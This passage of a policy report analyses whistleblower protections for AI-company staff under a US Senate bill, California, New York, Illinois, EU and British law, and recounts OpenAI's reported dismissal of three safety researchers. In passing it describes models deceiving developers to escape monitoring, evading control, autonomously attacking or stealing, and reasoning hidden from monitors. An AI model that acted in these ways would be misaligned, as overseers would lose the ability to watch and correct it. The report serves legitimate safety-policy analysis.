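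The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer felt hostile towards her or wanted revenge. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier elsewhere has still treated him worse because of his report. S. 1792 closely follows the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley on this point, so a court would probably read it the same way. The AI researcher could win even if her manager sincerely thought she would be better off at a company with stricter safety rules.

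Murray's later history shows the limits of the test. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial for a different reason. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect" the decision, but the appeals court held that the report must actually have affected it. That left Murray facing another trial 13 years after his dismissal.

Under the bill, an employee may sue in federal district court and have a jury trial if the Secretary of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days and she did not cause the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* compares this provision with Sarbanes-Oxley and the whistleblower laws on tax and car safety, and argues that moving to court protects employees from long administrative delays.

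But the bill expressly applies the aviation burdens of proof to complaints before the Secretary of Labor, while its paragraph on court actions covers juries and deadlines and does not mention the burden of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley applies the same burdens to both complaints and court actions. A company could therefore argue that an employee in court must meet the stricter ordinary test by showing that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. She could reply that Congress is unlikely to have meant her case to become harder because the Labor Department was slow. Gitau and colleagues praise the contributing-factor test as best practice, and one more sentence in the bill would ensure that it applies in court.

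The deadline for suing is also unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit filed more than 6 years after the retaliation "or" more than 3 years after the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts. Gitau and colleagues take the later of the two dates. Read literally, though, the sentence might bar a claim once either period has run out. An employee who knew on the day of her dismissal why it happened would then have 3 years instead of 6. The later date is the better reading, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of 10 years, which would have no purpose if every claim ended after 6.

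An employee who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had. She also receives twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The Secretary or the court may add any other appropriate remedy.

How much double back pay is worth depends on whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the researcher earns $560,000, half of it in equity, and spends one year out of work:

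Back pay without equity: 2 × $280,000 = $560,000

Back pay with equity: 2 × $560,000 = $1,120,000

If the "double" award leaves out equity, it only replaces the pay she lost. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows an employee to recover equity, but note that courts often treat its value as speculative and that one recent decision held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill does not expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. The bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" could cover that, and perhaps also exclusion from a share sale, but an employee in Daniel Kokotajlo's position would have to risk his savings before a court decided whether it does. Both groups want Congress to settle the point in the bill's text.

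### What the bill leaves out

The bill addresses secrecy contracts only after an employee has reported. A company could not use a contract to take away her rights or make her go through arbitration before she seeks a remedy. But it could still ask her to sign an agreement that appears to forbid the report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to ban such agreements, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities reports. One case under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty.

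The bill also may not protect an employee whose report reveals trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not expand the federal trade secret immunity, which is limited to reports of suspected violations of law. The researcher might argue that a failure to respond to a danger is such a violation because the bill calls it an "AI violation", but the bill uses that label only to define which reports it protects and does not require companies to respond to dangers. A company could therefore argue that sending its test records to an official was unlawful and so unprotected.

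Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so dismissal can also force them to leave the country. Reinstatement after a long case is of little use to someone who has already gone home. Gitau and colleagues would let such employees keep working in the United States for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They also want courts to be able to keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can already order early reinstatement, but only after it investigates and finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint.

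A company that loses pays only the employee. Gitau and colleagues point out that an award of $600,000 hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year, ten thousand times as much, on stock compensation. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose prison sentences for people who wilfully retaliate. To convict them, a prosecutor would have to prove intent, which Murray did not have to prove.

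The bill also offers no rewards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The SEC pays whistleblowers from the penalties it collects, but there is usually no penalty to share when a report concerns a danger that breaks no law. Congress would have to fund rewards for those reports another way.

The bill also neither lets an employee report anonymously nor requires officials to keep her name secret. Anonymity would help protect her from retaliation, but it would make a later claim harder, because she must show that her report contributed to her dismissal and the company will say it did not know who had reported. The bill protects people only for what they have done, so someone fired on the mistaken suspicion of having reported may have no claim. California's general whistleblower law covers some of these cases.

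The bill's most serious omission is probably a technical review of the danger. It does not require any agency to conduct one, so the researcher could win back her job while the filter stayed as it was. In her own case, a Labor Department investigator or a jury would have to decide whether 8 failures in 100 gave her reason to believe there was a substantial and specific danger. The bill would help by making the company pay for her expert witnesses, but only if she can find them and wins. A government technical office could check the evidence while there was still time to delay a release.

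Safety testers might also worry about reports that are part of their normal work. Capitol Releases describes a separate Grassley bill for federal employees, some of whom have had to meet a higher legal standard when their job was to report problems. S. 1792 sets no higher standard for employees with such jobs, but it does not expressly protect them either. The most likely whistleblower at an AI company is someone whose job is to test models, so it would be useful for the bill to expressly cover reports made as part of the job.

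Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no hidden benefit to industry in the bill, and that the most one could say against it is that it "doesn't go far enough". Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to pass it, preferably with their changes. Even without those changes, the bill would give the San Francisco researcher an argument she lacks under existing federal law.

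### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in 2025 to support the bill. They argued that past disclosures by technology workers had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". But by June 2026 the committee had taken no recorded action, and Legisletter listed only 1 of the committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor.

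That helps explain why Grassley turned to the defence bill in June. Congress treats the annual defence bill as must-pass, so a provision attached to it can become law without a separate vote.

In late September he tried another shortcut and asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill quickly, but any single member can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but its summary does not identify the bills.

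One recorded objection from that month concerned a different bill. On 16 September, the Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a proposal by John Kennedy, also a Republican, to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and wanted a committee to study the risks first. S. 1792 is also broad, covering every industry that uses AI, but it would not require anyone to redesign a product. We can therefore infer little from Paul's reasons about why a senator would oppose it.

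Wider negotiations were also going badly. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November elections.

S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November. Democrats won both chambers in the elections, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, and their public arguments over its AI provisions were mostly about chip exports to China. S. 1792 will lapse unless Congress passes it, alone or as part of another bill, before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, with its Democratic co-sponsors in the majority.

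### Whether federal law would displace state protections

S. 1792 has no clause that displaces state law. An employee in New York could use it alongside section 740, and one in California alongside SB 53. Other federal bills do threaten state protections.

Obernolte, who sponsors the House companion to S. 1792, also wrote the Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their 269-page draft, released on 4 June 2026, includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues rate those in Grassley's bill as the strongest on offer. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would also override state laws on how developers build AI models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on how people use AI would stay in force, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

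The sponsors later split up the draft and moved its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to Saxena, the act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Saxena's list of requirements does not include whistleblower protection, so it may not have survived the split. Trahan's office told Saxena that the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, includes whistleblower rules. If Congress replaced SB 53 without adding protections of its own, some Californian employees would have less protection than they do now.

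General employment laws such as New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would be safer from pre-emption because they do not regulate how companies build AI. But pre-emption could still weaken them indirectly. If a state safety rule is pre-empted, an employee can no longer rely on section 1102.5 to report a breach of it. Similarly, a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned that an earlier push for pre-emption would deprive whistleblowers of state AI safety standards. Section 740 would be weakened less because it also covers dangers.

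Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would pre-empt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. This would leave room for stronger state protections, but whistleblower laws are hard to rank by stringency because a state law might protect fewer kinds of warning than the federal law and still give employees better remedies. Congress could avoid this problem by adding a sentence that preserves all state protections against retaliation.

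## State, European and British rules for AI staff

While S. 1792 is pending in Congress, an AI employee's protection depends on where she works. The AI safety laws in California and Illinois include whistleblower rules, but New York's does not. The European Union and Britain apply their general whistleblowing laws to AI companies.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

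The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An employee who tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon is covered, but an engineer who maintains the servers and discovers that anyone can copy the weights may not be, because looking for that risk isn't her job. William Saunders said that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls, and many of them might have been in her position. The definition also doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

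A covered employee may make a report under SB 53 if she has reasonable cause to believe either that a developer has violated the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve a broken law, so SB 53 contains a narrow right to warn.

The casualty and damage figures, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, are only part of the definition of a catastrophic risk. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

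- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list probably excludes the San Francisco researcher's warning. Her filter is meant to stop the model from helping people break into computer systems. If a criminal used the model's answers to shut down a hospital network, a human would be directing the attack, and the list covers expert help only when it involves weapons. The number of deaths would not change this. Her warning would qualify only if she had reason to think the model could carry out a catastrophic attack largely by itself.

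The property figure may also cover fewer reports than it seems to. An unsupervised model that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but an employee who reports it is protected only if they also have reason to believe it endangers public health or safety. A court could read "safety" to include a huge financial loss, but the text doesn't require that reading.

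### Reporting and enforcement in California

SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so. An employee who used the office's public reporting form would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

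A frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. S. 1792 contains no equivalent rule.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. This gives some staff the anonymous route to the board that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted, but not the independent organisation they also asked for. Because the company can share reports as rarely as once a quarter, it could receive a warning six weeks before a model's release and not have to tell the directors until after the release.

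Under SB 53, an employee may use the anonymous reporting process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. She can therefore report an honest hunch, but the law would not stop the company from punishing her for it if it worked out who she was.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in every workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it.

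If an employee sues under SB 53, the burdens of proof are the same as in S. 1792, and SB 53 clearly applies them in court. The court may order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. SB 53 does not provide for double back pay, but the employee can seek its remedies in addition to those under other state laws.

A covered employee can also ask for a temporary court order while her case continues, for example to keep her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be especially valuable to a researcher whose visa depends on her job.

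### What California lost with SB 1047

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its whistleblower rules.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that SB 1047 would have let employees report non-compliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed also covered warnings of an unreasonable risk of critical harm when the developer had broken no law, and it counted contractors and unpaid safety advisers as employees. SB 53 keeps the Attorney General as a recipient, the anonymous reporting process and some protection for reports of danger, but it leaves out the contractors and advisers.

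SB 53 covered contractors until shortly before it passed. The committee lists their removal among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. As a result, the committee notes, SB 53 does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The veto of SB 1047 may have deprived employees of even more protection by blocking a rule outside the bill's whistleblower clauses. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct, would therefore have covered warnings about such a release.

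### Too narrow or unnecessary

Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that by March 2026 internet freedom advocates were arguing that legislators had watered SB 53 down too much for it to protect whistleblowers effectively. They have a good case, because the law excludes most of a company's staff from the danger category, and its list of catastrophes leaves out many serious dangers even when a covered employee reports them.

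Wiener's statement to the Assembly committee described the protection for covered employees but did not explain why other staff should go without it. A partial explanation is that SB 53 preserves section 1102.5 for everyone else, including anyone who reports a violation of SB 53 itself. But these other employees are not protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made the opposite complaint, telling the committee that SB 53 unnecessarily rewrote whistleblower law for one industry. They argued that tying protection to illegal conduct makes it clear who is protected, while researchers in a new field may disagree about what counts as a danger. This concern is reasonable and may help explain why California set such a high threshold. But the groups were wrong to claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects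 reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The state provision they cited, section 6310 of the Labor Code, concerns unsafe working conditions.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report each year, without naming anyone, on the employee reports the office has reviewed. A very low number of reports could mean that few employees qualify, that employees trust their managers, or that they fear them.

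### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions. The ten sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover matters such as safety plans, incident reports and penalties. The final version became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Older accounts of RAISE may describe employee protections that were later dropped. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that RAISE protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 for each violation, but it was citing an earlier draft. New York's legislators may well have left the protections out on purpose. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follow California's closely but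 omit the one that calls whistleblower protections a key way to increase transparency. Employees in New York lose fairly little from the omission, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already covers both violations and substantial and specific dangers.

Illinois did include whistleblower rules in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's danger threshold, anonymous process, notice rules and definition of a covered employee. It also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency.

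SB 315 leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees. It creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the conduct that can lead to a civil penalty. An employee who could rely only on SB 315 might have no way to enforce it.

She would be better off using the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who reports a danger in good faith to a supervisor, a board member or a government agency. SB 315 adds a ban on retaliation against an employee who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. Unlike the Act's main provisions, this ban doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect an employee who told a newspaper about a violation. An employer could argue that "any violation" means an actual violation. If that is right, an employee who made an honest mistake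 would have to rely on the Act's other provisions.

SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about how the law fits with other duties. A court would probably correct the mistake, but until the legislature fixes it, an employee can't be certain that her report is exempt.

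Illinois's whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, a year before large developers must have safety plans and independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During 2027 an employee could still report a safety incident that the company had hidden from the state, or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### The New York Attorney General's call for reports

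In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it confidentially through her office's secure portal. A law-firm summary on Mondaq lists her general civil powers and the laws she might enforce, including the state's SHIELD Act on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and, from 2027, RAISE.

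James's office invites reports and can keep them confidential, but it takes a law to make retaliation illegal if the employer finds out. An employee in New York would rely on section 740, but she could lose its protection if she used the portal without first trying to tell her employer.

The San Francisco researcher would take a greater risk. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General and to federal authorities, but not reports to James. Section 1102.5 might cover a report to another state's officials, but only if the researcher suspected a violation.

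James asked about unsafe conduct as well as illegal conduct, but the laws she cited deal with violations. Her office may learn about dangerous but lawful conduct that it has no power to stop. The office could still use a report about that conduct to warn another agency or ask the legislature for a new rule.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including former employees, job applicants and self-employed contractors. It therefore covers many of the outside testers whom California's legislators removed from SB 53.

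The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Users can anonymously report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions in any official EU language. But Article 87 did not apply until about eight months later. Until then, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act needed another legal basis for protection, for example by showing that the same conduct broke EU rules on product safety.

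The Directive still protects only reports about breaches of Union law, although a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a Union rule. This helps an employee who finds her company exploiting a loophole, but the Directive does not protect a warning about a danger that neither breaks a Union rule nor defeats its purpose.

This matters less for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The default threshold for this duty is 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Suppose the San Francisco researcher moved to the company's Paris office and worked on a model above the EU threshold. If the filter was the main safeguard against a large-scale cyberattack, she could use the same evidence to argue that releasing the model without repairing the filter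 would breach the duty to mitigate, so she would legally be reporting a breach.

Her argument would be weaker if the company had studied the failures and reasonably concluded that another safeguard would catch the requests. If the model was below the threshold, or the likely harm was serious but small in scale, she would probably need to find another EU rule.

### Britain

British law already protects some warnings about lawful conduct in every industry. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may report, without pointing to a breach of law, that the health or safety of any individual has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. An employee at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could use this category to report that a chatbot was contributing to psychotic episodes. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. According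 to Withers, the Act does not define that phrase, and tribunals have had to interpret it.

The health and safety category does not cover every serious danger from AI. If the San Francisco researcher worked in London, she could say that a break-in at a hospital would endanger patients, but a break-in at a bank might cost a lot of money without endangering anyone. A similar problem would arise if a foreign government stole a powerful model, because the employee might be unable to say whose safety was at risk.

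The British government asks about this gap in its 2026 consultation on whistleblowing. It wants to know whether the Act's existing categories are enough to cover new risks that AI may create to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. A national security category could help the employee who knew about the stolen model. But the government has only asked for views, and the consultation stays open until 8 January 2027.

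The consultation also covers other changes that would affect AI staff. An employee who says she was dismissed for whistleblowing has 7 days to apply for interim relief, under which a tribunal can order the employer to take her back or keep paying her until it decides the case. The government asks whether to allow 14 days. It is also considering whether to require private employers with at least 50 staff to have effective whistleblowing procedures, with civil penalties for those that don't. It thinks some self-employed people may have a stronger case for protection than volunteers, which could help freelance testers.

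### When a safety plan becomes law

An employee has less need of a right to warn when the danger she knows about also involves a violation of the law. Laws like SB 53 create new violations by requiring companies to keep their own promises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had pointed out a gap in existing law, much as Jacob Hilton did in 2024. It said that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol might be dangerous but might not break any law.

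California's SB 53 closes much of that gap. It requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a "frontier AI framework". The Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. RAISE does the same in New York from 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois from 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

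Suppose a company's plan promises eight weeks of testing before each release, and managers allow only two. An employee can now report this as a violation of the law without having to show any danger. Section 1102.5 would protect her even if she were not a covered employee. The alleged Bing tests in India would have been easier to report if a law like this had applied and Microsoft's published plan had required the safety board's approval.

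British whistleblowing law covers breaches of foreign legal obligations, so an employee in London who reasonably believed that her company had broken its Californian plan could report that too.

How much an employee gains depends on what the company writes. California requires a plan to address ten topics but sets no standards for the answers. A company can promise "appropriate testing" instead of eight weeks of testing, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to prefer the vaguer phrase. New York's RAISE Act is slightly stricter because it requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

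The company can also change its plan, and in California it has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. An employee might therefore see a release that contradicts the published plan without knowing her managers had changed it the week before. Section 1102.5 should still protect her report if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

The table compares four warnings from an employee at a large frontier developer, under the laws due to be in force on 1 January 2027. In each case, she has good evidence and reports to a permitted recipient.

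| Warning | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has broken its published safety plan | Protected for all employees | Protected | Protected once plans become compulsory in 2028 | Only if it also breaches Union law | Probably protected |
| The company followed its plan, but the model could help someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands | Covered employees only | Protected | Protected | Probably protected, as a failure to mitigate systemic risk | Protected |
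| A chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes, and no rule forbids it | Not protected | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| A weak filter helps criminals steal money but endangers nobody, and the company has broken no rule | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

In California, therefore, most employees are protected if they report that a company broke its safety plan, but not if they report that the plan was inadequate. This is a serious gap because companies write their plans before they know everything a new model can do. Suppose a plan relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and a change in training makes that reasoning less reliable. The company could still be following every step of its plan. A covered employee who reported the problem would be protected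 only if she had reasonable cause to believe it created a catastrophic risk. A colleague outside the safety team would have no protection unless she could find a violation.

Staff at smaller companies have less legal protection. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million does not have to publish a safety plan in any of the three states. It still must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could report a lie about a dangerous model. If the company stayed silent about the danger, an employee in New York or Illinois could still report the danger under the state's general whistleblower law. In California, only a covered employee warning of a catastrophe could do so.

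## Company promises and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI

A company can promise its staff more protection than any of these laws gives them. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked AI companies to promise four things: not to ban criticism over risk, to provide an anonymous way to report, to be open to criticism, and not to punish staff who disclose confidential information after other processes have failed. AI companies have since promised parts of this, mostly in policies that outsiders can't read. The main test of such promises so far is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

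### What the companies promise

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, compares six companies in its undated *AI Companies*. Only OpenAI makes its policy and reporting system public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose a bare minimum, and none of the six publishes the outcomes of the reports it receives. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

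The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies about their whistleblowing policies. The institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to its public "Raising Concerns Policy" of October 2024, while Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but did not publish them. The institute then marked each policy out of 10 in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The overall mark also covers criteria that this table leaves out.

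| Company | Range of people protected | Access to the policy | Information about reporting outside the company | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The differences between the first three are too small to mean much, partly because some marks depend on what a company says about itself. Anthropic got full marks for the range of people its policy protects, although outsiders could not read the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company had described whom the policy covers in its survey answers. Meta's 8 for access can be consistent with AIWI's finding that its policy is not public, because the institute asked whether the people covered could easily find the policy, whereas AIWI asked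 whether the public could see both the policy and the reporting system. Microsoft appears in neither comparison.

On the letter's first point, OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses after the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements. Those agreements became public only through a leak, and outsiders would probably need a similar leak to learn what other companies ask departing staff to sign.

On the second point, SB 53 has required anonymous reporting for some staff since January 2026, so the 2025 marks may be out of date. But an anonymous channel can still send reports to the wrong people. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if an employee who used them made a claim.

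Companies' openness to criticism is harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes repeated conflicts between Google and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. It found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between summer and November 2025. Such a record includes only disputes that become public, so a company whose staff are too frightened to speak could look better than one whose staff argue openly.

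OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October 2026 that the company has never dismissed employees for raising concerns and does not do so now. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its policy forbids retaliation and protects external reports. OpenAI's statement is narrower than the letter's fourth principle, which would also protect an employee who reveals confidential information to support her concern. Most disputes are likely to be about that information, because a company can welcome a warning and still punish the employee for disclosing confidential evidence with it.

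### What a promise can and cannot do

A company's promise can immediately protect employees who warn about lawful dangers. A company could announce that it will not fire any employee, in any office, for reporting that its chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes, though SB 53 would not protect that report. It could also let staff talk to people whom no American statute for private employees lists as recipients of such reports. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, access to its systems much like an employee's. It told its own employees in writing to share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as the design of its models.

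But the company decides whether it has kept its promise. Suppose the San Francisco researcher works under a policy that forbids retaliation, and her company says it dismissed her for late work. The people who investigate her complaint work for the same company, and she can't make them show her their emails. A court might treat a written policy as part of her contract. But Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff are employed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed.

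Vague wording makes a promise even harder to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety plans of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The best plan, Anthropic's, scored 34%, the median was 18%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many commitments were so loosely worded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. These plans cover catastrophic risks, not whistleblowing, but a promise to treat concerned employees fairly has the same weakness if it does not define unfair treatment.

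A company that wanted staff to trust its promise could write it into its SB 53 safety plan, which California's Attorney General can enforce. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own plan.

### The three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that AI developers should preserve their ability to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Wang, a co-author, became a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging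 Face, and that Korbak was its technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

All three had voiced alarm in public while they worked there. In posts collected by thezvi, Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had joined more than a thousand employees of AI companies in a July letter that called for slower development.

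*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes the months before the dismissals. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

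Korbak was arguing inside the company that METR would not get enough access to investigate the break-in properly. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

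### Two accounts of the dismissals

The researchers say that OpenAI's reasons are a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property.

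OpenAI gave Wang a different reason for her dismissal, saying that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says she had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

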